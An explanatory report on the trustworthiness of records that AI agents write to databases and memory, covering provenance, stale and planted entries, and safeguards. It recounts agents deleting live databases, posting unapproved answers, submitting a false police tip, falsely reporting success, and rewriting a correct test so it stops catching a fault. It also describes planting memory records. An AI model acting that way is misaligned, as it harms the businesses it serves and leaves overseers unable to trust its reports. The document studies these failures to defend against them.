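# Trusting databases and records that AI agents have edited

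## How one agent's entry becomes another agent's fact

Companies increasingly let AI agents write to the databases their businesses depend on. An agent is a language model that carries out tasks by calling tools, which are small programs that search a mailbox, run a query or change a field in a database. When an agent updates a customer's address or labels a server as a test machine, it leaves a record, which here means any stored entry that a later agent can read. A store is the database or memory that holds these records. A system of record is the store an organisation treats as authoritative for a kind of fact, such as the payroll system for salaries or the vendor file for suppliers' bank accounts. For customers, contacts and deals, it is usually the customer relationship management (CRM) system.

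Agents spend much of their time reading what other agents wrote. A later agent usually sees only a record's value, without its provenance (who or what wrote it, when, and on what evidence) or the date it was last checked, so it can mistake an earlier agent's guess for a fact. Most of these errors come from ordinary clerical work rather than from an attack.

### How a record reaches an agent

A language model works only on the text inside its context window, the limited span it can process at one time, so it has no direct access to a database. The survey *Memory for Autonomous LLM Agents* (2026) equates this window with the agent's working memory. To use a record, the agent writes a query, and a surrounding program runs it on the database, either as an exact lookup (vendor number 2207) or as a search for entries worded like the question. The program then pastes the results into the window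 as more text, next to the user's instructions and the agent's own notes.

A clerk might copy "net 30", meaning payment within thirty days of the invoice, from one vendor's signed contract, while an agent guesses the same terms for another vendor. When a model retrieves the two entries, their text is identical. The model can tell them apart only if the store recorded where each came from and returns that information with the value, and often it does neither. According to the survey *Always-On Agents* (2026), agents' logs of past events typically enter the store "without the metadata any later forget, audit, or rollback operation would need".

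Some memory software removes the hedges that people and models use when they are unsure, which might otherwise show that an entry was a guess. Kwon (2026), in *Manufactured Confidence*, tested two products, mem0 and LangMem, that use a language model to condense conversations into short standalone facts. Both turned every tentative remark that someone named Alice had been promoted into a flat statement that she had administrator clearance. A plain store that kept the original words did this to none of the remarks.

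The loss matters because models respond to the phrasing. Kwon gave five models the same false claim about Alice in seven wordings and counted how many access requests they wrongly granted. When the claim was stated flatly, every model wrongly granted 81% of the requests, the most possible given the mix of requests. Attributing the claim to a "system of record" changed nothing. "Alice is probably an admin" cut wrongful grants to between 0 and 40%, depending on the model, and "recorded but never verified" cut them to 1% or less. The word "reportedly" barely reduced them on most models. The scenarios were small and hand-built, and the models were well behind the best of late 2026, so the ordering of the wordings deserves more weight than the percentages.

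### An invented example: paying a vendor

The following case is invented. A food company starts buying boxes from a supplier, Halden Packaging, and four agents share the paperwork.

The research agent has to fill in Halden's vendor profile. It searches the company's mail and finds an invoice for a trial order fourteen months ago, with a bank account ending in 4471, and an email in which a Halden salesman says customers usually get thirty days to pay. The agent reasonably notes that the account is probably still current, that the terms are probably net 30, and that a contract would settle both. But the tool it uses to update the profile accepts only an account number and a payment term, with no field for uncertainty. The updated profile doesn't show that the invoice was fourteen months old, that the payment term came from a salesman's remark about what customers usually get, or that nobody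 asked Halden. If the database logs who made the edit at all, it may log only the account that all the company's agents share.

A second agent looks for incomplete profiles. It tests whether each required field contains a value in the right format, finds that Halden's fields do, and sets the profile's status to "complete". This means only that the fields are filled in, but a later reader who doesn't know the procedure can easily think the values were checked. The edit also resets the profile's last-modified date to today, even though the account number is fourteen months old.

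The third agent writes a monthly digest of new suppliers for the accounts department. For Halden, it writes "onboarding complete, net 30, bank details confirmed." No step in the process confirmed anything, but summaries of complete profiles tend to use that word. The digest is now a second record that agrees with the profile, and it goes into a shared folder with no link back to the profile or its edit history.

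The fourth agent receives an invoice for €18,400. The account number on it ends in 9026, because Halden changed banks in the spring. The agent notices the mismatch. It has been told to be wary of invoices with altered bank details, a common form of fraud, so it checks the company's own records. The profile has 4471, and the digest lists the profile's bank details as confirmed. The agent trusts these two internal records over one outside document, so out of caution it rejects the correct number and pays 4471.

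Each agent did roughly what its instructions required. The damage came from provenance decay, which is the loss of a record's origin, evidence or scope as it passes through summaries, copies and new sessions. In Total Retail's *The Compliance Nightmare*, a marketing-software executive imagines a similar chain in which three agents build up a fictitious buyer in a CRM. Kwon tested a situation closer to the payment case, in which an agent approved or refused expenses using a budget figure that was out of date and too high. On all five models, about two-thirds of the agent's decisions were wrong.

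A phone call to Halden would have saved the payment. Kwon's access tests gave the agent a similar check, a staff directory it could compare with its memory. With the directory available, wrongful grants fell to zero on the three models tested, and the agent still approved the legitimate requests. The directory was built to be correct, though, and a company would gain nothing from checking a record against a second source copied from the first.

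### Five records at 95 per cent

A payment like this one rests on several records at once. Say it needs five: the vendor's identity, the bank account, the payment terms, the purchase order and the delivery note. Say each is right 95% of the time, and that the errors are independent, so that one record's being wrong has no bearing on the others. The chance that all five are right is then

0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.95⁵ ≈ 0.774

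or about 77%. Records that look excellent one at a time support a conclusion that fails more than one time in five. With ten such records the figure drops to 60%.

If all five values come from one document, so that they are right together or wrong together, the chance that all are right rises to 95%. (No pattern of dependence can raise it above that or lower it below 75%, its value when no two records are ever wrong at once.) But shared errors are harder to detect. When errors are independent, about 90% of failures involve exactly one bad record and four good ones, and a delivery note that contradicts a purchase order gives somebody a reason to look. When errors are fully shared, the bad records agree with each other, so no contradiction among them prompts a check.

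The problem is much worse when an agent relies on several records to confirm the same fact. If each record has a 5% chance of being wrong, the chance that five independent records are all wrong is 0.05⁵, or about one in three million, but if the five are copies of one record, the chance is still 5%. The paying agent counted Halden's profile and the digest as two independent sources when they should have counted as one.

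### Four defects that look alike

A bad record looks the same in the context window whatever is wrong with it, but the remedies that could work depend on the cause.

Some records are false when written. Liu and Zhao (2026), in *Memory Is a Derivation*, compared memories that agents' writing software had produced from long conversations with the conversation that preceded each one. Of the 391 memories they could settle, 78, or a fifth, were unsupported or contradicted by the conversation. Such software can invent a detail, drop a qualification, record a plan as an accomplished fact, or join two true statements with a cause that nobody mentioned. For example, if a user mentions moving to Boston and having a new job, the memory may say that the user moved because of the job. The one-fifth figure is a rate of unjustified entries and only loosely a rate of false ones, because an unsupported memory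 can still be true and models supplied the labels. The study also examined memories of conversations, not vendor files.

Other records were once true but are now out of date, as Halden's account number was. Kwon tested this without any planted remark, using a user, Alice, who had been an administrator but had since lost that rank. When the conversation included the correction, both memory products stored the lower rank, and the agent wrongly granted none of 16 requests. When the correction happened in another session, both products kept the old rank as a current fact, without qualification, and the agent wrongly granted 11 of 16 requests with one product and 12 with the other.

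*Knowing the Store* (Mullick and Tüzün, 2026) distinguishes stale records that have been superseded by a newer value, retracted by somebody, or expired because their date has passed. In this scheme, expiry follows from the date of the event, so an expired record can still be tagged "active". Mullick and Tüzün asked models to judge, before retrieving anything, whether a store held a record that would make the answer wrong. With an accurate summary of the store, Claude Haiku 4.5 scored 0.82, where 0.5 is chance. With a summary built from one store's own metadata, it scored 0.71, and GPT-4.1 mini fell from 0.73 to 0.60. The stores were synthetic, but the models were the same with both summaries, so the drop came from the store's metadata.

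A record can also be true and still mislead when applied outside its scope, the conditions under which it holds. Halden may well give thirty days on orders from one plant and fourteen from another, but a field called "payment terms" has no room for the difference. Deployment metadata, the stored facts about running software such as its owner, its version and whether it is a test or a live system, is full of statements that hold only under certain conditions. An agent at the software firm PocketOS made a scope error in April 2026. TechRepublic's *AI Agent Reportedly Deletes Company’s Entire Database, Admits to Violating Guardrails* recounts that it guessed that deleting a storage volume in the staging environment, a rehearsal copy of the live system, would affect only staging. The agent never recorded this guess, but if it had saved it as a note, the next agent would have read it as a rule.

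Finally, an outsider can plant a record. In Kwon's tests, a single planted remark, once a memory product had rewritten it, was enough to make the agent grant every request that the false rank would have covered. A planted record affects its reader the same way an honest mistake does. But the outsider chooses the wording, and can make the record sound confident and perhaps give it a false origin, so a remedy that relies on how a record describes itself is weakest against planted records.

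### Documented cases

Problems with agents that can change live data were publicly known by July 2025, when Replit's AI coding tool wiped out a software company's database, according to a Fortune report cited by the newsletter AI Eng Simplified. A false entry is harder to notice than a wiped database, and the best first-hand description of one comes from a developer who found it more or less by luck.

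Ward (2026), in *The decision was mine, except I never made it*, describes watching an agent's reasoning at work and seeing a line very close to "Phil decided I need to do it this way." Philip Ward had not decided this, and wanted the opposite. He stopped the agent and asked about the line. The agent could not tell where it came from, because an earlier agent had put it in a document without identifying itself as the author. Ward reports that this has happened a few times. He does not know how many cases he missed, since no alert or control helped him find the ones he caught. He does not suspect malice. Models describe joint work in phrases like "we decided" and "you approved", and sooner or later one of those phrases is written to a file, where it remains after the run ends.

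Ward also argues that a human name on an entry makes matters worse, because an agent that would question a stale or odd entry will defer to a human decision. This is plausible, but it is one man's observation. Kwon found that claims of authority added nothing, but this does not really count against Ward's argument, because statements without them had already produced every wrongful grant the test allowed.

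A better-supported case comes from Meta, which confirmed the incident. In March 2026 an engineer asked an internal agent to analyse a technical question that a colleague had posted on a company forum. The agent posted its answer publicly, without approval, and the answer was wrong. An employee acted on it, and for almost two hours staff had access to company and user data they were not authorised to see, according to The Verge's report in the AI Incident Database. ITPro's *Meta engineer trusted advice from an AI agent* gives the duration as over two hours. Meta classed the incident at its second-highest level of severity and maintained that "no user data was mishandled". A forum is less formal than a database, but as in the Halden example, the agent wrote an unchecked answer where colleagues look for checked ones.

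In Philadelphia, a false tip from an AI model nearly reached detectives who might have acted on it. On 18 July 2026, Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted a tip through a police website about unsolved murders, claiming to recall someone "matching the description" near the scene. ABC News' *Anthropic AI model made false tip in unsolved Philly murder* (2026) reports that the model had been generating and performing example tasks on randomly chosen web pages. Its instructions prohibited logging in, buying things and entering personal data, but not submitting forms. The police system flagged the tip as spam, for reasons the department has not explained, and detectives never saw it. The department did not know that an AI had written to its files until 7 October, eighty-one days after the event, when Anthropic reported the submission, which it had discovered on 28 September.

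In two further cases, an agent relied on a bad record of unknown authorship. After a run of outages on its shopping site, Amazon stated that one of them involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had inferred from an outdated internal wiki. The extent of AI's role is in dispute. Fortune (2026) relays the Financial Times's finding that an internal document had listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a longer series of incidents, and that somebody deleted the reference before the meeting it was for. Amazon's own account is still a clear example of a stale record misleading an AI tool and then the person who followed its advice. In July 2026, an OpenAI coding agent reportedly finished a set of software tests and then emptied the table of users as cleanup. According to the AI Incident Database, the stored address of the "test" database pointed to the live one.

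Ward's case is the only one of these in which one agent wrote a false entry and another obeyed it, and he stepped in before it did harm. The Halden sequence, which involves several agents and ends in a loss, is still hypothetical, though every step in it has a documented counterpart. A real case like it would be hard to document, because an investigator would need to know who wrote each entry, and that information is lost as entries pass from agent to agent.

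### Three views on what to do

One view is that an agent should trust a record only as far as its recorded origin warrants, which means keeping the record's provenance and its lineage, the chain of earlier records and sources it derives from. A second view is that a proposed record should pass an admission check, a test of whether the evidence supports it, before it enters the store. A third is that no stored record is safe to act on by itself, so an agent should do a re-check, a fresh look at the outside source, before it does anything important.

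Many designs combine the three views, but they compete for the same money and time, and they differ on questions that can be answered. Trust by origin assumes that CRMs, vendor files and deployment systems keep lineage in a form an agent can read, and how many do is still unknown. Checking records on entry may be enough if the errors that get through disappear over time. It will fail if agents copy those errors faster than anyone corrects them, so that the false share, the fraction of the records on a topic that are false, keeps growing. How much damage a last-moment check can still prevent depends on how fast and how far a bad entry spreads. All three views also rely on some kind of confirmation, which raises the question the paying agent got wrong, of when a second record that agrees with the first counts as evidence and when it only repeats the same guess.

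## The case for trusting a record by its recorded origin

The agent that paid Halden Packaging's old bank account saw the number ending in 4471 but not where it came from. If the vendor profile had also shown that another agent copied the number from a fourteen-month-old invoice, and that nobody had asked Halden about it, the paying agent would have had good reason to doubt the profile as well as the new invoice. Supporters of trust by origin want every store to return this information with every value.

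Recording origins can help even if it makes no record more accurate. Suppose a company has 1,000 vendor records. People typed 700 of them from signed contracts and got 1% wrong, while agents inferred the other 300 and got 20% wrong, so the store contains 7 + 60 = 67 errors. A reader who can't tell the two groups apart has to treat every record as 6.7% likely to be wrong, which is far too low for the inferred records and too high for the typed ones. A reader who can see the origins can check the 300 inferred records first and find about 90% of the errors (60 of 67) after checking 30% of the records.

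Kwon's access tests suggest that models can use such information, since marking a claim as unverified almost eliminated wrongful grants.

Recorded origins also help after somebody finds an error. An investigator can follow the links back to the step that went wrong, then forward to the records that depend on it, and withdraw those records. This works only if the chain has no gaps, so *A Survey on Long-Term Memory Security in LLM Agents* (Lin, Hao and colleagues, 2026) proposes that every entry should be traceable to its first write, through any summaries or mergers.

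### Why a row is there, and where a value came from

*Why and Where* (Buneman, Khanna and Tan, 2001) defined two kinds of provenance long before language models began editing databases. "Why" provenance is the source data that influenced whether a piece of data exists, and "where" provenance is the place in the source from which a value was copied.

Cheney, Chiticariu and Tan (2009), in *Provenance in Databases*, explain the difference with an online travel portal. One table lists agencies and their phone numbers (home cities omitted):

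| Row | Agency | Phone |
|---|---|---|
| t1 | BayTours | 415-1200 |
| t2 | HarborCruz | 831-3000 |

The other lists their tours (prices omitted):

| Row | Agency | Destination | Type |
|---|---|---|---|
| t3 | BayTours | San Francisco | cable car |
| t4 | BayTours | Santa Cruz | bus |
| t5 | BayTours | Santa Cruz | boat |
| t6 | BayTours | Monterey | boat |
| t7 | HarborCruz | Monterey | boat |
| t8 | HarborCruz | Carmel | train |

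A customer asks for the names and phone numbers of agencies that offer boat tours. The database matches the two tables by agency name, keeps the boat tours, and returns BayTours (415-1200) and HarborCruz (831-3000).

HarborCruz is in the answer because of rows t2 and t7 together. BayTours is there because of either {t1, t5} or {t1, t6}, since one of its two boat tours is enough. Each of these sets is a "witness", meaning a set of source rows sufficient to put that line in the answer. If t5 is a mistake, BayTours still belongs in the answer because of t6, but if t1 is a mistake, both witnesses fail because both contain it. An older method simply listed t1, t5 and t6 as the rows that contributed, which doesn't show that t1 is required but only one of the two tours is.

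Where-provenance traces a value to individual cells. The number 415-1200 comes from the phone cell of t1, so if a customer reports that the line is dead, that is the cell to correct. Where-provenance also depends on how the query is written. Two queries can return the same answer, but if one takes the agency's name from the first table and the other takes it from the second, the name's where-provenance differs.

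In Halden's profile, the where-provenance of 4471 is the account line of an old invoice. The status "complete" has no where-provenance because the second agent didn't copy it from anywhere. Its why-provenance is the set of filled-in fields that led the agent to choose it. A reader who could see this would know that "complete" meant the fields were filled in, not that they had been checked.

A query is a fixed rule, so a database can work out both kinds of provenance exactly. A language model that reads ten emails and writes one sentence follows no such rule. Software can list the emails that were in the model's context window, but it can usually only estimate which of them the sentence is based on.

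### One vendor field in W3C's terms

The World Wide Web Consortium (W3C), which sets technical standards for the web, published *PROV-DM* (2013), a general vocabulary for provenance that also covers work done outside a database query. It has three basic types. An entity is a thing with some fixed aspects, such as a file or a particular version of a field. An activity happens over a period of time and uses or produces entities. An agent is anything that bears responsibility for an activity or an entity, so the term covers people and organisations as well as software.

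The research agent's edit to Halden's account field would look like this:

| PROV term | Halden's account field |
|---|---|
| Entities | The old invoice; the field value 4471 |
| Activity | The profile update, with its start and end times |
| Usage | The update read the invoice |
| Generation | The update produced the value 4471 |
| Derivation | The value 4471 came from the invoice |
| Attribution | The research agent is responsible for the value |
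| Delegation | The research agent acted for the purchasing department |

If somebody later changes the field to 9026, the new value is a separate entity, which PROV can link to the old one as a revision. The monthly digest is another entity, derived from the profile. An agent that traced the profile and the digest back would arrive at the same invoice and know that it had one source for the account number instead of two. If the log was complete, it would also see that no activity in the chain involved asking Halden.

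Derivation is the difficult entry in the table. W3C gives the example of a painter who mixes some paint but never applies it to the canvas. The painter used the paint while making the picture, but nobody would normally say the picture derives from it. PROV provides a way to record a derivation but doesn't specify how to establish that one occurred.

Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *From Agent Traces to Trust*, also distinguish what influences an agent's output from what supports it. A false memory can cause an action without supporting it. So a perfect log of what the paying agent read would show which records could have influenced the payment, but somebody would still have to judge whether those records justified it.

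### Agent Zero Memory: an origin for every item

Zhu and Wu (2026), in *Agent Zero Memory*, describe a memory system from their company, Zero Labs, that draws on a user's conversations, files and connected services such as Gmail. Every item has one of five origin types (scan, infer, doc, dialogue or manual), a creation time that cannot change, and a pointer to its evidence. The pointer may pass through intermediate summaries but must end at raw material, such as a conversation turn or a file. An inference therefore has a different label from something the user said, much as biological databases use codes to show what kind of evidence supports an annotation.

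The system keeps a timeline of events, a graph that connects people and projects to those events, and a set of reference notes built from the user's curated notes. It adds new events to the timeline without replacing old ones, so if a launch date changes, the timeline keeps both dates and the evidence for each.

A small classifier first determines whether a question needs memory. If it does, a model searches the three stores in parallel and a final step merges the results. Each search follows a rule that Zhu and Wu call a citation lock. The answer may cite only items that the model opened during the search, and at least one cited item must support each claim. If the model can't find support, it must decline to answer.

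Zhu and Wu go too far in concluding that this makes fabrication structurally impossible. Software can enforce the part about opened items, because it can track which items the model opened, but deciding whether an opened item supports a claim takes judgement. The item can also be false. For example, a model asked for Halden's bank account could open the profile, cite it correctly and answer 4471. The evidence pointer would help only if the model followed it to the invoice and noticed the date.

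The system answered 95.6% of 500 questions correctly on LongMemEval and 93.6% of 1,540 on LoCoMo, two standard tests of memory over long conversations. The best published results from rival systems were about one point lower. Zhu and Wu attribute the results to the memory's structure and provenance, because eight language models scored within 3.4 points of each other on LongMemEval. On LoCoMo, however, the seven models they tried ranged from 81.1% to 93.6%, so the choice of model mattered there.

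They also didn't test the system without its origin labels and evidence pointers. The only component they varied was the search method, which changed the score by less than two points. The results show that a memory with detailed provenance can perform very well, but not how much of that is due to the provenance.

### TierMem: summaries that lead back to the original text

Software that summarises a conversation has to choose what to keep before anyone knows the next question. *From Lossy to Verified* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a summary that reduces "severe peanut allergy" to "dietary preferences". If the user later asks whether a snack is safe, the summary is useless, and nothing in it shows that a more specific statement existed.

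The TierMem system keeps the full conversation in a raw log that nobody can alter, divided into pages of about 1,000 tokens (the short pieces of text that models process). It also keeps a layer of summaries, each linked to the pages it came from. For every question, the system retrieves some summaries, and a small model called a router decides whether they contain enough detail. If they do, the system answers from them; otherwise, it reads the linked pages and may then search the rest of the log for up to three rounds. It can also save what it found as a new summary, linked to the pages that support it.

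On LoCoMo, the summaries alone gave 75.5% correct answers and the raw log alone gave 87.3%. TierMem with its router reached 85.1%, which recovers about four-fifths of the difference. On LongMemEval, the summaries gave 67.8%, the raw log 80.8% and TierMem 75.2%, so the router recovered a little over half.

Zhu and colleagues report that TierMem needed 54.1% fewer input tokens on LoCoMo than always reading the raw log. That figure excludes the 584 tokens per question that the router reads, and including them makes the reduction 46%. The average time per question fell from 17.2 seconds to 6.8.

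Most of the summary-only version's errors came from information the summaries had lost. For 41% of its 378 wrong answers on LoCoMo, the summaries lacked the necessary information, and for another 29% they had only a vaguer version of it, such as "her home country" where the conversation had "Sweden". The router is also a weak point, since it sent only 72% of the questions that needed the raw log there. An agent that doesn't realise a summary lacks the detail it needs will never follow the summary's link.

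TierMem tests the links themselves, which Agent Zero Memory does not. Zhu and colleagues ran a version that kept the raw log but searched it without the links from the summaries. It scored 83.6%, against 85.1% with the links. On the questions that the router sent to the log, the links raised accuracy from 77.5% to 81.7%. So of the 9.6 points that TierMem gained over summaries alone, about 8 came from having the original text and only 1.5 from recording which page each summary came from.

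This supports keeping the sources as well as links to them. The test probably undervalues the links, though, because it measured only whether the system found the right answer, not whether an auditor could trace a wrong one, which is a large part of what provenance is for. Such tests are scarce. Wang and colleagues reviewed 71 works on tracing what agents do and found no benchmark that covers the whole chain of provenance.

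### Signed entries and their parents

A link or an author's name is of little use if anyone can change it. *MemLineage* (Ouyang and Hou, 2026) gives each memory entry a cryptographic signature, which lets a reader confirm who wrote it and that nobody has altered it since. Each entry also records when it was written, a trust level, a digital fingerprint of the source data, and a list of the earlier entries that influenced it. The extra processing takes less than a millisecond per operation.

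The parents are necessary because a signature proves only who wrote an entry. If an agent summarises an unreliable web page, the summary carries the agent's valid signature and looks as trustworthy as any other entry the agent wrote. In MemLineage, low trust passes from parent to child if every link in the chain is strong enough. The agent can still recall a low-trust entry in conversation, but the software blocks sensitive actions, such as payments, that are based on it.

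Choosing a threshold for link strength is hard because the strength is itself an estimate, which may come from another language model. In one of Ouyang and Hou's simulations, the first link has a weight of 0.9 and each later link has 70% of the previous link's weight, so the fifth has a weight of 0.9 × 0.7⁴ ≈ 0.22. If the threshold is 0.3, the warning attached to the original source doesn't reach the fifth summary. A lower threshold would preserve the warning, but it would also mean distrusting entries that the source barely affected.

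### How provenance decays

A system can record origins carefully and still lose them, because agents constantly rewrite what they store. This provenance decay happens in at least three ways.

The oldest argument for trusting a record by its recorded origin is that a summary or copy keeps the conclusion and drops the source. In *Data Provenance*, a set of lecture slides, Buneman, Khanna and Tan (2001) observed that provenance is "typically lost" when people copy, transcribe or transform databases. Language models do this far more often, and they can also change how certain a statement sounds. Lin and colleagues describe an experiment in which a user made a claim in one session and researchers tested the agent in a new one. The agent's stored notes sometimes expressed the claim more confidently than the user had, and editing the notes made the agent rely on the claim less.

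Zhu and Wu, whose system competes with the memory product Memobase, say that Memobase deletes raw messages after processing them, so nobody can trace a stored fact to its source or correct a misreading by checking the original messages.

Labels can also disappear between sessions. In 101 of 110 cases examined by Ahad, Hossain and colleagues (2026), a trust label set in one session was gone when an agent read the saved document in a later one. A label that exists only in the program running a session is lost when the session ends, even if the document is saved. Ouyang and Hou point out that earlier designs apply trust labels while an agent plans its work but don't carry them into the summaries the agent writes. The remedy in both cases is to store the label in the record and pass it on to anything the agent derives from that record.

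In the third mechanism, an agent writes down a permission or a procedure but omits the conditions under which it applied. This can leave the record's author, date and source intact. Liang, Fernández Fisac and colleagues studied this in *The Memory Trap* (2026), using ordinary requests and no attacker.

In the main experiment, an agent worked on one of 20 minor coding chores, such as deleting an outdated to-do file. When it asked for confirmation, the user replied with something like "you don't need to keep asking me." The agent finished the chore and wrote a note for future sessions. In one note, it wrote that the user "does not want to be asked for confirmation before taking actions".

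Five Claude models wrote 599 such notes. Liang and colleagues compared each note with the user's instruction on a five-level scale, from permission for one action on one occasion to general permission for irreversible actions that affect other people. The notes were broader than the instruction in 93.0% of cases, by about two levels on average.

They then gave the notes to agents in new sessions with 300 simulated tasks where mistakes would have serious consequences. In each task, the agent could discover a problem by asking the user or running a check. Without any memory, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.7 went ahead unsafely less than 1% of the time. With the notes, Sonnet 4.6 did so in 66% to 81% of runs, depending on the type of task, and Opus 4.7 in 35% to 58%. The original chores were all coding, but the effect was about as large in everyday tasks.

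Liang and colleagues also tried giving the agents the raw transcript of the earlier session instead of the note. This comparison matters most for trust by origin, because a well-kept link would lead to the transcript. Unsafe actions fell in all eight comparisons, to between 10% and 60%. The benefit was greatest when the task involved a single decision, where agents took 4 to 20 times as many unsafe actions with notes as with transcripts. When Sonnet 4.6 had to work through a batch of decisions that somebody had already reviewed, with one harmful item among them, it acted unsafely about 83% of the time with either.

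In a separate experiment, agents repeatedly repaired software tests that were out of date, then met correct tests that had caught a broken safeguard. In 82% of runs with its own notes, Claude Sonnet 5 changed the correct test so that it no longer detected the fault. It did this in only 1% of runs with transcripts and 3% with no memory.

Going back to the source often helps a great deal, but some models overgeneralise even when they have the user's exact words. Notes that looked broader weren't reliably more harmful, so a reviewer can't rely on reading the notes to find the dangerous ones. The experiments have limits. Most of the models came from one family, the tasks were simulations designed to reveal harmful behaviour, and the software loaded each note automatically, whereas an agent with a large store might never retrieve it. Liang and colleagues also didn't test notes that linked to their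 transcript, so whether agents would follow such a link is unknown.

A provenance record in a vendor file or a CRM needs a field for scope. An entry such as "Written by the purchasing agent on 3 May, from an email by the plant manager" can be accurate in every detail and still omit that the email was about a single order.

### A good source can be out of date

The most obvious objection to trusting a record by its origin is that a record from a good source can still be wrong. The number 4471 had nearly ideal provenance, since Halden itself issued the invoice and the research agent copied the number correctly, but it was still wrong.

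Zhu and Wu describe memories read directly from a source as "true unless the source changes", and their system updates such memories when it detects a change. This works for a live document, such as a shared price list, but fails for an invoice. If the supplier changes banks, the old invoice stays the same, so the system detects no change and keeps the outdated bank details.

A date helps because it shows how old the evidence is, but it doesn't show whether the fact has changed since. A supplier may keep an account for twenty years or close it a week after sending an invoice.

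Ranking sources by trustworthiness can also make matters worse. The paying agent rejected the correct account number because it followed a rule that the company's own records outrank outside documents. Lin and colleagues report from retrieval experiments that heavier penalties for untrusted sources could restore accuracy but could also exclude good evidence from those sources.

Still, the agent's rule went wrong partly because the agent knew so little about where the records came from. It compared "our records" with "an outside invoice". With the full lineage, it would have compared two invoices that both appeared to come from Halden, one fourteen months older than the other. The agent still couldn't have known which number to use, because the newer invoice might have been a forgery. But it would have seen that the case was less clear than it looked, and would have been more likely to ask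 somebody to phone the supplier. Provenance therefore seems more useful for finding records that need checking than for deciding which records are true.

### Readers may see the origin and ignore it

All this assumes that readers act on provenance when they have it. Martin-Boyle, Leckey and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *PaperTrail*, with discouraging results. They asked 26 researchers at NASA to edit two drafts written by a language model, one comparing four papers about Mars exploration and the other defending one of those papers against criticism. Participants could question the model as they worked. They saw ordinary source citations for one draft and used an interface called PaperTrail for the other. PaperTrail splits the model's answers into claims, matches each claim with evidence from the papers and flags claims that have none.

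With PaperTrail, participants' average trust in the model fell from 4.22 to 3.68 on a seven-point scale, but their editing hardly changed. On a measure where 1 means a participant left the draft unchanged, the average was 0.73 with ordinary citations and 0.75 with PaperTrail, a difference well within chance. Participants also found PaperTrail harder to use and were no more confident in their final text.

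Martin-Boyle and colleagues suggest several explanations. Learning a new interface in a session of about twenty minutes may have distracted participants from editing. The interface's openness may have made people trust the whole system more even as they trusted the model less. Or it may have reassured some participants and alarmed others, so the effects cancelled out.

The study is weaker evidence against provenance than it first appears. Both groups of answers came with sources, so it compared detailed provenance with a simpler kind and provides little evidence about having none. It measured editing by how many words changed, and correcting a false figure changes very few. The sample was also small, with 26 participants left after 12 of the 38 were excluded. Even so, the participants were experienced researchers, and after becoming more doubtful of the model, they still left about as much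 of its text in place as before.

Agents could be better than people at checking where a record came from, because they don't get tired of following links and a company can require them to do it. But they may be no better at using what they find, and in one experiment source marks did not help them. It is safer to block a payment that depends on a low-trust entry, as MemLineage does, than to display a warning and let the person or agent reading it decide whether to pay.

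## The case for checking records before they are written

A label showing where a record came from helps only if readers act on it. Checking records before they are written doesn't depend on readers in this way, because a record that fails the check never enters the store.

The strongest argument for checking records before they are written is that mistakes are easier to find and correct then. When the research agent filled in Halden Packaging's profile, the only mistake was the account number. By the time of the payment, the profile's status, the digest and a bank transfer all depended on it. Anyone who found the mistake then would have had to correct all of these and look for anything else that relied on it. The evidence was also easiest to examine at the start, when the old invoice and the salesman's email were already in the agent's context window. A company may also read a record hundreds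 of times after writing it, so one check on entry could make hundreds of later checks unnecessary.

### An agent's report of success is not enough

The easiest check would be to ask the agent whether its update worked. *One Success Isn't Reliability* (Li, Ko and colleagues, 2026) tests how far such reports can be trusted. Its benchmark, Thinkingbox, has 507 tasks in online retail, hotel booking, car insurance, and staff support at a bank and a consulting firm. In each task, an agent talks to a simulated customer or employee, follows a written policy, and uses tools to read and change records. Software then compares the final database with the one a correct run would leave. The agent fails if any change is wrong, missing or extra. In 30 tasks, the agent's last message is also checked.

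Each model attempted each task 20 times, starting from a fresh copy of the database each time. Claude Opus 5, the best of the 18 models, succeeded in 66.5% of its runs. It succeeded in all 20 runs on 241 tasks, fewer than half of the total.

Li and colleagues examined how the failed runs of 12 of the models would have looked to an observer who didn't inspect the database. Of 121,680 runs, 79,853 failed. In 81% of the failures, the agent had made a change and ended the conversation normally. In 67%, the last tool response also contained no error. Therefore, at least three in five of the runs that changed something and ended normally were failures. These models succeeded in only about a third of their runs on average, so the proportion would be lower for the best ones.

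Almost every failed run left the database in the wrong state, often in several ways at once:

| Difference from the correct database | Share of failed runs |
|---|---|
| A field has the wrong value | 78% |
| A list or table has the wrong number of entries | 57% |
| There is an extra record or change | 43% |
| A required record or change is missing | 25% |

In one run, a bank employee with read-only access to an application asked for write access. The tool returned an error because the agent hadn't revoked the existing access first, but the agent told the employee, "I've updated your access accordingly." In another run, a $745 kitchen mixer was stuck with the carrier and fifteen days overdue. The agent marked the customer's complaint "solved" when it should have put it on hold. A later agent that read this ticket would have had no reason to look for the mixer.

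*CRM-Agent-Bench* (Banerjee, Lan and Cao, 2026) found a similar but smaller gap between what agents said and what they did. It tested 16 systems on 555 customer-management tasks in nine areas of business. Each task has its own requirements, which can cover the agent's tool calls, their order, the reply, the final state of certain records, and actions the agent must avoid. The systems met every requirement on 64.3% to 83.6% of tasks. For the four systems examined more closely, grading only the reply would have raised the success rate by 10.5 to 11 percentage points. Gemini 3.8 Flash, which ranked first overall, would have scored 94.4% instead of 83.6%.

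On the 180 tasks that specify a final state, the systems left the database in the wrong state between 3% and 26% of the time. This benchmark is more lenient than Thinkingbox because it checks only the fields listed for each task, so an unintended change elsewhere in the database can go unnoticed.

One of its cases shows that an agent can report the right result and still leave the record wrong. Claude Sonnet 4.6 processed a $15.50 payment and correctly reported that the customer had earned 155 loyalty points. When the simulated customer asked for details that the tools hadn't returned, the agent wrongly claimed that it had made up the earlier result. It later ran the whole checkout again, which created a second transaction and raised the points balance to 310. The agent had made the required calls in the right order and stated the right number of points, so only the check on the final balance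 failed.

Both benchmarks use invented companies and simulated users, so their failure rates may not match those of real businesses. But their results are a good reason to inspect the database itself, and those from Thinkingbox also suggest how much a reliable check could help. Kimi-K3 succeeded in 57% of its runs, but on 94% of tasks it succeeded at least once in 20 attempts. If software could tell whether a result was correct before saving it, an agent could work on a copy of the database, discard failed attempts and try again. Thinkingbox can check results because somebody worked out the right answers in advance.

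### Comparing the change with what was approved

*Beyond Approved Actions* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) applies the same idea in EffectMatch, a program that checks an agent's changes, such as marking an invoice as paid, before they become permanent.

1. Before the agent acts, the application that assigned the task lists the exact changes it will accept. Here, the invoice's status goes from "pending" to "paid" and nothing else changes. The approval works once, and it lapses if the situation changes, for example if the company blocks the vendor.
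2. EffectMatch confirms that it can observe or block every route by which the command could make a lasting change. If it can't, it doesn't run the command.
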